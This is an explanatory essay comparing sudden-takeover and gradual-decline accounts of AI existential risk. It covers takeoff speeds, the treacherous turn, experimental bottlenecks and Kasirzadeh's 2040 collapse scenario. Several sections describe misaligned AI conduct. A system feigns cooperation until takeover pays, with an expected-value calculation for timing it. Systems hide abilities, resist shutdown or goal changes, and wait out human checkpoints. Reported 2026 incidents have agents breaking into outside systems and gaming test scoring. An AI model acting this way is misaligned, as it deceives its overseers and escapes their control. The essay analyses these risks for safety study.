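# Sudden takeover and gradual decline: whether two views of AI risk describe different causal pathways

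## The two views, and what "fast" and "gradual" refer to

Some researchers and philosophers think artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They disagree about how it would happen. Some expect a sudden takeover, in which very capable AI systems seize control and humans cannot get it back. Others expect a gradual decline, in which AI weakens the institutions people rely on, or replaces people in the work and decisions that give them influence, until nobody can undo the damage.

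The standard illustration of a sudden takeover is a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made popular in 2003. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses it as the model case. Engineers tell a superintelligent system, one whose abilities far exceed any human's, to make as many paperclips as possible. The system will make fewer paperclips if someone switches it off, and more if it controls more metal, energy and factories. It therefore gets rid of the people who might switch it off and turns everything within reach, including human bodies, into paperclips. The system acts without malice, but it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The engineers wanted paperclips, but did not intend the system to kill people to make them.

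*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people lose influence without anyone having to seize power. Firms hand work to AI, and later management decisions too, because competitors who do so are cheaper and quicker. Labour's share of American GDP, which has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, falls towards zero. Governments come to rely on taxes on AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens whose work they no longer need. GDP may rise throughout. Eventually people can neither command resources nor influence outcomes, and in the worst version they cannot afford land, energy or other necessities. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word "alignment" to whole societies, so that an economy is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want. An economy can therefore become less aligned, as it does in this scenario,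 even if every AI system in it does exactly what its owner asked.

Both stories describe a causal pathway, a chain of causes leading to an outcome, which people can break at one or more links. In the paperclip story, they could decline to build the system, give it a better goal, or keep a working off switch. In the story of decline, the links are competition between firms, falling wages, and a state with a new source of revenue. An off switch on any single system would change very little there.

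### Three speeds

"Fast" and "gradual" can describe at least three things. One is the growth of AI capability. Researchers use "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Another is the loss of human control, meaning the power to steer or reverse events. A third is the arrival of the final harm, whether that is mass death, collapse or destitution. These can happen at different speeds, even though all three are fast in the paperclip story and all three can be slow in the story of decline.

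Suppose that only capability grows quickly. A laboratory's AI systems go from human level to far beyond it within months, and they do as they are told. Laws and habits change slowly, so people hand over decisions across several decades, and the standard of living declines over generations. The blogger Scott Alexander starts from a related premise in *Tales Of Takeover In CCF World*, where capability grows quickly and people hand big parts of the economy to millions of AI assistants of near-human ability. Control moves by delegation, in which people give AI systems decisions and access, and a fast takeoff does not by itself determine how long that takes.

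Now suppose that only the loss of control is fast. AI has improved slowly for forty years and runs the power grid, the payment system and much of the army. One night the systems lock their operators out. The lights stay on and the shops stay full for a long time afterwards. Humanity loses the ability to choose its future that night, but the resulting harm grows over centuries.

Kasirzadeh describes a scenario, set in 2040, in which only the harm is fast. Disinformation, insecure household devices, surveillance and automated job losses have been weakening societies for years, and no superintelligence is involved. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Blackouts set off market crashes, then riots, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars that weakened governments cannot contain. The scenario belongs to the gradual view even though it ends suddenly, and an observer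 who saw only the ending might well group it with the paperclip scenario. Kasirzadeh does not specify how long the slow part lasts, and the time axis in her diagram comparing the two kinds of catastrophe is purely illustrative.

### Why steady growth can be quick

Progress is continuous when it has no jumps, so that each system is somewhat better than the one before. Continuous progress can still be fast, though people often assume it leaves plenty of time. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, by Alexander, compares it to Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point on its face is close in height to the points a millimetre away. Alexander was writing about a 2023 forecast by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Davidson expected about three years to pass between AI that could do 20 per cent of human jobs, measured by economic value, and AI that could do all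 of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. Alexander also points out an oddity in the vocabulary. AI is more capable in a "slow" takeoff than in a "fast" one until the two curves meet, because early AI already speeds up research a little.

Growth can be this quick without a jump because training an AI model takes far more computation than running it. Davidson worked through the arithmetic for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Training took an estimated 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, and he assumed it lasted four months, which gives about 3 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second. Running the model takes roughly 10¹² calculations for each token (a word or piece of a word). The chips used for training could therefore produce some three million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 tasks at once at ten tokens a second each. The ratio of training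 computation to computation per token grows with the size of the model. Davidson then imagined a model two generations later that matched the average OpenAI researcher. The company's research staff would in effect go from hundreds to tens of millions, a roughly 100,000-fold increase, and his best guess was that AI able to overthrow humanity easily would follow in less than a year.

This calculation doesn't require a break in any trend. It does assume that more researchers would mean faster progress, and Davidson granted that the size of that effect is hard to know and that laboratories could choose not to use AI in this way. His fuller model includes a term for bottlenecks, because a million tireless programmers may still have to wait for a training run to finish or for someone to build a chip factory. How much those bottlenecks slow progress is an empirical question that figures from 2023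 cannot settle.

Steady growth can also look sudden to anyone who watches the wrong measure. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal prints a paper about a benchmark, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, even though the growth rate is the same.

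### How slow is "slow"?

Bostrom gave the word a definite scale in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He measured takeoff by the clock, from roughly human-level machine intelligence to intelligence vastly greater than that of all humanity combined:

| Takeoff | Duration | Room to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost none; preparations must already be in place |
| Moderate | Months or years | Some, though little for new institutions |
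| Slow | Decades or centuries | Governments can react, and developers can test each step |

Later writers use the word "slow" without Bostrom's time scale. Bostrom would class Davidson's three or four years as moderate, but Alexander admits that he and others had been calling this kind of forecast a slow takeoff. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff by economic output instead, as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows by about 2.8 per cent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and in a slow takeoff this would come before the even faster growth of the one-year doubling.

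Output depends on how widely the world uses AI as well as on how capable AI is, and these can change at different rates. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposes another measure, progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials and spacecraft. On the classic fast view, AI becomes superhuman within months while physical technology hardly improves, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive in months or less. On what she calls the slow view, AI must first automate factories and chip plants as well, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that many people who are not worried about existential risk expect human-level AI very soon but expect it to transform the world very slowly. If she is right, people disagree mostly about how fast such AI will change the world, rather than when it will arrive.

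These scales all concern the rise of AI or its effects on the economy. For the catastrophe itself there is an older classification, by Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*. He sorted the ways in which humanity's future could go terminally wrong into four groups:

- A *bang* is extinction in a relatively sudden disaster, by accident or on purpose.
- In a *crunch*, human life goes on but can never develop into "posthumanity", Bostrom's term for a far more advanced successor to the present human condition.
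- A *shriek* is a posthuman future that realises only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable.
- In a *whimper*, a posthuman civilisation arises and then loses what we value, gradually but irrevocably.

Bostrom put "badly programmed superintelligence" among the bangs. His four groups sort catastrophes by both speed and outcome, but only the definitions of bangs and whimpers mention speed. Gradual disempowerment fits none of the groups neatly. It resembles a crunch if people live on with no prospects, and a whimper if a civilisation run by AI counts as posthuman.

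Bostrom's definition of existential risk doesn't mention speed either. It requires only that the outcome destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord is stricter. Kasirzadeh quotes him as taking a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. She takes this to mean that the catastrophe must be sudden, and calls the conventional view the decisive hypothesis. That reads a little too much into Ord's words, since a society can also pass a decisive point slowly and without noticing. The early literature also covered slow endings. Bostrom, whom Kasirzadeh uses as her main representative of the decisive view, included them in his 2002 list as "whimpers". Her claim is about the predominant narrative, though, and she acknowledges that a growing number of writers on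 AI risk do not share it.

### From a dispute about speed to a dispute about causes

Kasirzadeh traces the worry that machines might come to dominate people back to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. His argument is the origin of what is now called the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI progress by doing AI research.

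In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated, on a blog with thousands of readers, whether such a process would be sudden. Hanson began by observing that tools help to improve other tools, sometimes in loops, but that bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. He expected an AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones, with many inventors and no single moment of change. Yudkowsky expected AI to reach superintelligence between a few hours and a few years after researchers began to build human-like systems. Hanson has also argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double in months, but he doubted that one project could leave the rest of the world behind.

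Christiano defended the gradualist side in 2018 and debated it with Yudkowsky in late 2021, though he gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one third. His main argument was that a slightly worse but still useful version of any impressive technology usually comes first. Yudkowsky replied that this usefulness might never show up in the economic figures. Regulators can keep self-driving cars off the road for years, but an AI could cause a catastrophe without their approval. A deceptive system could also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to win. He also expected sudden jumps in ability, like the one from chimpanzees to humans. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas AI companies work directly on making their products useful and would find the easy gains early. Much of the dispute was about whether people would see the danger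 while they could still act. By then, Christiano had also described failures in which society slowly loses control before anything dramatic happens.

Kasirzadeh's paper, first circulated in 2024 and revised in 2025, shifted the argument from speed to causes. Her accumulative hypothesis is that smaller AI-caused harms build up and weaken society until a trigger brings irreversible collapse. She argues that this is a different causal pathway from a takeover by a superintelligence. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require a trigger, a jump in capability, or a coordinated attempt by AI systems to gain power. It can happen through ordinary competition, and their account doesn't specify how many years it would take.

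One view would rule out the other if, for instance, a takeoff lasting a few months left no time for institutions to decay. If both processes can occur in the same world, perhaps with one creating the conditions for the other, a person can consistently fear both. A separate question is whether the views describe different causes or the same causes acting at different speeds.

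## The case for a sudden takeover

Kasirzadeh's decisive hypothesis describes an outcome, an abrupt catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI. Its proponents argue for it by describing the causes. In their account, AI systems take over the work of AI research, and their abilities then grow faster and faster. Some of these systems are misaligned, and power would help them with nearly any goal. People would stop a system that grabbed power too early, so a capable one has a reason to behave well until it can succeed.

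Bostrom set out most of this argument in *Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated it for a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people lose control by default if they build superhuman AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* the same year, a scenario that gives dates for the steps. A fictional company uses each generation of AI to build the next, and one generation is misaligned. In one of the two endings, the company keeps using it because a rival is close behind, and the AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone.

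In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call it "decently likely" that an AI will improve itself at unprecedented speed. But their argument requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. On their account, rapid self-improvement would shorten the time people have to prepare, but the danger comes from the systems' goals and the incentive to wait.

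### When AI does the research

The feedback loop is easiest to see when the number of computer chips is fixed and only software improves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this case, counting training methods, model designs, data and the tools built around a model as software. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more able ones, which then improve the software further. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each improvement takes more effort than the last.

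Forethought uses an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month to show how progress could slow down or speed up. Two papers are enough to double the AI's efficiency, after which the same chips can run two such AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the later doublings take only three papers and then 4.5, the three last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

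The number r captures the balance. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles, where cumulative input is all the effort so far added together. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* that cumulative input is the right measure because a field that doubles its staff overnight doesn't have twice the technology the next morning.

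The speed of the loop depends on r. If one doubling of input gives r doublings of software, then one doubling of software needs 1/r doublings of input, so total input must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each software doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before. But with software that is twice as good, the same chips supply twice as much research labour. Time is effort divided by labour, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

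If r is exactly 1, the factor is 1 and software grows at a steady exponential rate. If r is 1.5, the factor is 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79. If r is 0.7, it is about 1.35, so each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. Starting from a first doubling of six months, the lengths in months are:

| Doubling | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.8 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
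| Third | 3.8 | 6.0 | 10.9 |
| Fourth | 3.0 | 6.0 | 14.6 |
| Fifth | 2.4 | 6.0 | 19.7 |
| Total for a 32-fold gain | 19.9 | 30.0 | 59.3 |

In the r = 1.5 column, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before, so even an endless series of doublings would take a finite time, 6 / (1 − 0.79), or about 29 months. In the model, software quality becomes infinite at that point. The first ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take roughly 26 months, and the next ten take less than three months.

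Software progress cannot actually become infinite. A chip performs a limited number of calculations each second, and any task needs some minimum number of them, so there is a best possible program for a given set of chips. As software approaches that limit, further gains become harder to find, r drops below 1, and the growth curve flattens into an S shape. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the growth of the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million. The next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years, but growth has since slowed. The case for a sudden takeover depends on how far software can improve beyond the first automated researchers before it reaches the limit, and Forethought says there is tremendous uncertainty about this. If there is room for ten doublings, it doesn't matter that progress cannot become infinite.

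Progress can also be fast in a fizzle, because r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, not how fast it starts. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7, but the first doubling takes only a month because so many AI researchers start work at once. Software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

Researchers have tried to estimate r from periods when people did the research. The research group Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other areas run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. Davidson and colleagues cite 0.5 to 2 as a reasonable range after allowing for the shortage of chips for experiments, and they put the chance that progress would accelerate through software alone at about 50 per cent. They raise this to about 90 per cent if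 AI and robots also design and manufacture the chips, though the need for factories would delay that version of the loop. Neither probability accounts for regulation or other delays that people might impose.

These numbers are far from conclusive. The range for r includes values on both sides of the point where the behaviour changes, and it comes from fields that resemble today's AI research to varying degrees. Software also cannot double every two weeks if each new model needs months of training, unless training gets faster too. Forethought thinks faster training is plausible because past improvements have made training more efficient. In 2026, laboratories published figures on how much of their research AI now does, which are more direct evidence than chess programs.

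Yudkowsky and Soares argue that in such loops, a smooth change in a cause can produce a sudden change in its effect. They compare the loops to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases slightly less than one further neutron on average and runs away if it releases slightly more. Adding a little uranium moves this average smoothly from below one to above one. The average closely resembles r, except that r tends to fall as a field matures. In AI research, the share of the work that AI can do rises smoothly, and the loop closes fully only when AI can do all of it.

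### Why power would be useful

Two claims, which Kasirzadeh traces to Bostrom, explain how a rapid increase in an AI's capability could lead to harm. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a highly intelligent system can have a worthless or terrible goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. In an example credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a system asked to prove a mathematical theorem takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser has a different final goal, but it also seizes those resources because they help it achieve that goal.

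Neither thesis establishes how likely a takeover is. If the orthogonality thesis is true, bad goals are possible, but training may produce them often or rarely. If the instrumental convergence thesis is true, power would be useful to a system, but seizing it might not be worth the effort. A system whose only goal is to finish today's accounts gains nothing from a takeover that would last until next year. A system with several goals may find that a takeover advances one and harms the others, and it may object to the lying or killing involved.

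Proponents can answer that companies are not trying to build such modest systems. A customer who asks an AI to run a business for a year wants a system that plans ahead, cares about results and finds ways round obstacles. Proponents also imagine a superintelligence with so many easy routes to power that it could pick one that breaks none of its own rules. Their argument therefore relies heavily on the assumption that the system would be overwhelmingly capable. If a takeover is difficult, would take too many resources or is likely to fail, then even a misaligned system may do better by continuing to do its work.

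According to a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the book's central thesis is unproven because three questions remain open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The third question depends a good deal on whether a system's misalignment would become apparent early.

### Waiting until it can win

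*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, tells a story that begins with driverless trucks and military drones. They cause some accidents, better versions cause fewer, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A research team then builds a general AI and tests it in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no damage. The AI behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so the team lets it out. It then turns on them, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

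The evidence in the story is sound, but the team can't use it to determine what they need to know, which is whether the AI shares its developers' aims. A weak AI will cooperate if it shares those aims, but also if it doesn't and understands that the developers can switch it off. Good behaviour in the sandbox is expected in both cases, so observing more of it doesn't help to tell them apart.

A misaligned system could turn hostile suddenly even if its abilities improve steadily. Suppose it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and continued cooperation at 60. If p is its chance of success, an attempt has an expected value of 100 × p, so cooperation is better as long as p is below 0.6. If p starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month as the system's abilities improve, the system will cooperate for five years, with no hostile acts, before it has a reason to attempt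 a takeover. A patient system might wait even longer, since a later attempt has better odds.

The last step of the argument therefore predicts a sudden break however capability grows. The calculation contains no feedback loop, and it works just as well if r is 0.7. It also explains why small takeovers would not precede the large one, since a system that seized a single data centre would alert everyone while they could still respond. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, describes a system that, at the critical level of ability, becomes able to take by force what it previously had to obtain through cooperation and to resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals.

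Bostrom adds a version in which the AI behaves well at first without planning to betray anyone. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and for a long time the best method it knows is to be helpful, charming and profitable. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to realise that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If it already has a decisive strategic advantage, it does this. If not, it may hide the idea until it has one. The AI's goal stays the same while its available options change, so developers who read its intentions a year before the turn would have found no hidden plan, only a wish to please.

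The argument for waiting is weaker when a system may not get a later chance. AI companies often retrain and replace their models, and a system that expects its next training run to change its goals, or expects a successor to replace it, gives up its only chance by holding back. In the calculation above, the value of continued cooperation might fall from 60 to 10. An attempt with a 20 per cent chance of success would then look worthwhile, although four out of five such attempts would fail in public. A system may also misjudge its own strength, particularly if its abilities are uneven. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives reasons of this sort (changing model weights, uneven abilities, a slow takeoff) for doubting the older assumption that no visible failure would come before the catastrophe.

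Bostrom has a partial answer. A system that expects its successor to share its goals may have no reason to resist being replaced, and might even malfunction in a way meant to make the engineers who examine it trust the next model too much. This works only if the goals carry over from one model to the next, which developers might prevent. Yudkowsky and Soares give a blunter answer in *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of their supplement: "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They accept that weaker systems may fail in public but doubt that people would draw the right conclusion. The *AI 2027* scenario also includes a warning, when researchers find evidence that their system is working against them, but in the darker ending the company carries on anyway.

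The two sides disagree about a period that misaligned systems may pass through, when they are able and willing to try for power but not yet able to succeed. If this period is long, people will see failed attempts and can learn from them. But if it is short, or if the systems recognise it and wait until it has passed, the first serious attempt will succeed.

### The limits that experiments set

The arguments so far take for granted that a superintelligent system could turn its intelligence into power quickly. The most detailed recent challenge to this comes from Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, breaks a fast catastrophe into a chain of six conditions, where "fast" means anything from minutes to a couple of weeks:

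1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs for a catastrophe at the start or lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns that knowledge into control over critical systems.
5. The knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe.
6. It quickly uses that ability for catastrophic ends.

This route to takeover requires every condition to hold. Luuk leaves the last condition, which concerns alignment, to others and focuses on how quickly a system could gain knowledge and control.

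Learning about the physical world requires experiments, which take time. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. A chemist with a brilliant idea for a drug must still spend days or weeks making the molecule, weeks or months testing it for toxicity, and years running clinical trials. Luuk argues that Archimedes was as gifted as anyone who came after him but could not have arrived at relativity without the observations and mathematics of the next two thousand years. A superintelligent system would start with everything its human contemporaries know, but it would have to wait for experimental results as they do.

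Luuk also derives a cap on how much intelligence can speed up a search. In the model, a researcher chooses which of many hypotheses to test. With probability b, which represents intelligence, the researcher picks the best one available. Otherwise the choice is random and succeeds with probability q, the share of hypotheses that are good. The chance of a productive choice is therefore b + (1 − b)q. Luuk compares a "regular" agent, with b = 0.1, to a superintelligent one, with b = 0.9. If half of all hypotheses are good, their chances are 0.55 and 0.95, so the superintelligent agent is only 1.7 times as fast. Its advantage grows as good hypotheses become rarer, but can never exceed a factor of nine (0.9 / 0.1).

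Luuk then simulated such agents searching through 100 linked hypotheses, some of which they could test only after confirming others, with various numbers of useless hypotheses mixed in. A test took one unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 units in the physical ones. Some scenarios added ten checkpoints at which an agent had to wait for authorisation. The average times to reach the end of the search, over 100 runs each, were:

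| Scenario | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in hand, no useless hypotheses added | 22 | 12 | 1.8 times |
| Most knowledge in hand, many useless hypotheses | 98 | 13 | 7.5 times |
| Digital, little knowledge | 90 | 11 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with checkpoints | 146 | 52 | 2.8 times |
| Physical, little knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
| Physical, with checkpoints | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

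Luuk sees a dilemma for anyone who expects a fast takeover. Intelligence gives a large advantage only when the search is hard, but in the physical world a hard search requires slow tests, so a system can be nine times as fast as its rivals and still take years. Checkpoints also slow the superintelligent agent proportionally more than the regular agent, because the superintelligent agent wastes so little time elsewhere. In the digital domain, they make the superintelligent agent almost five times slower and the regular agent only 1.6 times slower.

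The simulation illustrates this reasoning more than it tests it. The superintelligent agent takes about 93 times as long in the physical domain as in the digital one, but Luuk had set each physical test to last 100 times as long, so most of the gap comes from that assumption. The cap of nine comes from the choice of 0.1 and 0.9. Against an agent that chooses almost at random, the cap is 1,000, and the simulated advantage in the physical domain reached 82. Nobody has measured where human scientists or future AI systems belong on this scale. Luuk also assumed that the checkpoints work, since no agent in the simulation can evade the delays they impose. Even with these delays, the superintelligent agent finishes the digital search in about a third of the regular agent's time.

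The cap also compares only one agent with one other. Planned Obsolescence imagined a laboratory whose research staff grows 100,000-fold, with all those researchers able to test different ideas at once. Luuk replies that running experiments in parallel yields more results but doesn't shorten any single experiment, and that a system needs permission and money to run thousands of laboratories. This is right about a clinical trial but less clearly right about research in which better instruments could shorten every later test. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation leaves out this possibility.

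A larger limitation is that Luuk's "fast" applies to the whole chain, starting when the superintelligent system first exists. A system that is willing to wait needs only the final seizure to be fast. It could appear to cooperate for three years while its developers run the experiments, build the laboratories and grant the permissions, since all of this would also be useful for curing diseases. Luuk describes the chain as sufficient for a fast catastrophe but not necessary for every kind, and allows for slower routes. The bottleneck on experiments therefore counts heavily against Bostrom's takeoff of minutes, hours or days, but much less against a treacherous turn.

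### Where tests are quick

The most important exception to the experimental bottleneck, which Luuk concedes, is purely digital work, where an experiment can take seconds and a system can run many at once. Such work includes breaking into computer networks, manipulating financial markets, and much of AI research. AI research may matter more than the rest to the case for a sudden takeover, because the loop described by r runs entirely on chips. Its slowest experiments are long training runs, which cause real delays, but far shorter ones than clinical trials do. Capability therefore accelerates mostly in the domain where the experimental bottleneck is weakest.

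An AI that quickly gained digital abilities would still have to use them to take control of power stations, weapons or laboratories. Luuk would place the defences there and "put physics in the loop", by requiring several people to approve a critical action, giving each system only the access it needs, and using physical keys that no software can turn. The obvious objection is that a superintelligence would find a flaw in any complicated set of defences, which would leave alignment as the only protection. Luuk answers that superintelligence doesn't guarantee success, because the AI would have to find the flaw, gain the access needed to exploit it and act before the defenders respond, and each of these depends on how a particular system is built. But companies have commercial reasons to remove slow approval steps, and people may give an AI the access it would otherwise have to steal.

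Events in 2026 gave some indication of how well digital barriers contain AI agents. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organisations' systems without authorisation during tests. In Anthropic's cases, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. In an OpenAI test, hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages and joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

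These incidents are good evidence that AI agents will take consequential actions that no one has approved, and that barriers can fail without being noticed by the engineers who rely on them. They also show a little instrumental reasoning, since the agents sought access as a means to another goal, but that goal was immediate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and investigated the Hugging Face attack, concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic found that its models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in those cases. Neither account describes a system gathering power to use years later.

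The agents also acted as soon as they could, and people found out. This counts against the idea that every misaligned system will hide until it is sure to win, and it fits the view that weaker systems make visible mistakes first. It is much weaker evidence about whether a stronger system would hide, because a system waiting for its chance would have no break-ins on its record. In August 2025, before any of these incidents, Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that a disaster clear enough to serve as a warning would almost certainly come from an AI much less capable than the kind they fear. To find out whether a well-behaved system is waiting, researchers would have to study its reasoning and its training, or test it in situations where it believes it could win.

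## The case for collapse through accumulated harm

In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, the danger comes from the combined damage that many AI systems do to the societies that use them. The systems may be ordinary ones, such as chatbots, trading programs and the software behind a news feed, and they may do exactly what their owners bought them to do. Unlike the argument for a treacherous turn, the hypothesis does not depend on an AI system's goals or on whether the system is hiding them.

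The decisive hypothesis concerns "abrupt large-scale events", whereas the accumulative hypothesis combines gradual decline with a sudden event. Smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience, its ability to absorb a shock and recover, "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Both the decline and the trigger are necessary, because a resilient society would recover from the trigger and a fragile one could carry on for years without one.

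The smaller disruptions are what researchers usually call social or ethical risks, such as disinformation, mass surveillance and job losses from automation. Researchers tend to treat these as separate from existential risks because the damage is limited and people can recover from it. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told CNN that his worries were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, and that he did not consider hers "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh replies that such harms can interact and add up, and she hopes this argument will bring the two camps closer together. She restricts the claim to "critically significant" social risks but leaves open how to identify them.

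Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total alters the climate. Carbon dioxide accumulates because much of it stays in the atmosphere for centuries. The damage from faked videos or waves of redundancies accumulates only if societies repair it more slowly than new damage arrives. She allows for some repair, since her diagram shows the accumulative path as a zigzag with local recoveries along a worsening trend. But she assumes the worsening trend on which the hypothesis depends.

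### How a local failure spreads

She uses systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a connected whole affect one another, to explain how small harms could become a global one. The analysis follows a failure through four stages: an initial disturbance, its spread through the network, its amplification, and a shift of the whole system to a different state.

Suppose that a fault in a bank's AI model causes it to reject loan applications from healthy small firms. This perturbation propagates when other banks buy the same model's scores. Firms that cannot borrow then miss payments, which appear to confirm the low scores and cause the model to lower them further, amplifying the original error. If enough firms close, skilled workers leave the region and the remaining firms lose their customers. The local economy has then gone through a transition, and correcting the model will not be enough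 to restore it.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the early stages with existing systems. A small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in a financial market, and the failure of one power station can spread through a grid. She distinguishes two ways AI systems could amplify such failures. One system's mistake can grow as others build on its output, or a disturbance can travel around a feedback loop and return stronger each time.

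She applies this to three parts of the global system, each with its own feedback loops: the economy, politics and the military. In the economy, the gains from AI go mostly to people who already have the resources to adapt, which widens the gap between them and everyone else. In politics, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. The parts also affect one another. For example, military uses of AI change both the balance of power between countries and the technology that governments pay for.

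Her analysis yields three differences between the pathways:

| | Decisive pathway | Accumulative pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local disruptions |
| Spread | Pervasive, reaching every important subsystem | Selective, through particular clusters of subsystems |
| Development | Immediate acceleration in one direction | Slow accumulation of disruptions that interact |

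The last difference is whether anything counteracts the process once it begins. In the decisive pathway, a superintelligence that acquires more computing power becomes better at acquiring still more, and nothing counteracts this growth. In the accumulative pathway, courts strike down abuses and engineers fix faults at first, but this capacity for correction weakens as disruptions accumulate, and each new disruption becomes more likely to worsen the existing ones.

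The two pathways differ most clearly at the start. Once an accumulative collapse is under way, it spreads to nearly everything and accelerates in one direction, as a sudden takeover does. Whether the pathways are distinct therefore depends largely on what happens between the slow decline and the final collapse, which Kasirzadeh describes only in a scenario.

### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh calls her 2040 scenario "perfect storm MISTER", after its five groups of harms: manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, AI assistants help people make decisions and keep them company, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data over the internet.

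AI-generated propaganda, tailored to each person, has made rational public debate nearly impossible. People can no longer be sure that a message from a friend is real. Criminals break into household devices and combine them into networks that attack power grids and communications. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies have adopted surveillance methods once associated with authoritarian states, and citizens censor themselves because someone might be watching.

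Automation has also eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and AI systems do much of the new work, including their own maintenance. Political constraints and corporate resistance to taxes have prevented an adequate basic income. The richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one, which have separate technologies and financial systems and use AI to wage economic warfare.

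When the cyberattack on the power grids sets off the market crashes, riots and wars, the earlier harms make the crisis worse. Manipulation has already destabilised the markets. Years of disinformation have made people distrust one another and the authorities, so order is harder to restore. Minor faults in AI systems become serious in the turmoil and spread to hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a global response.

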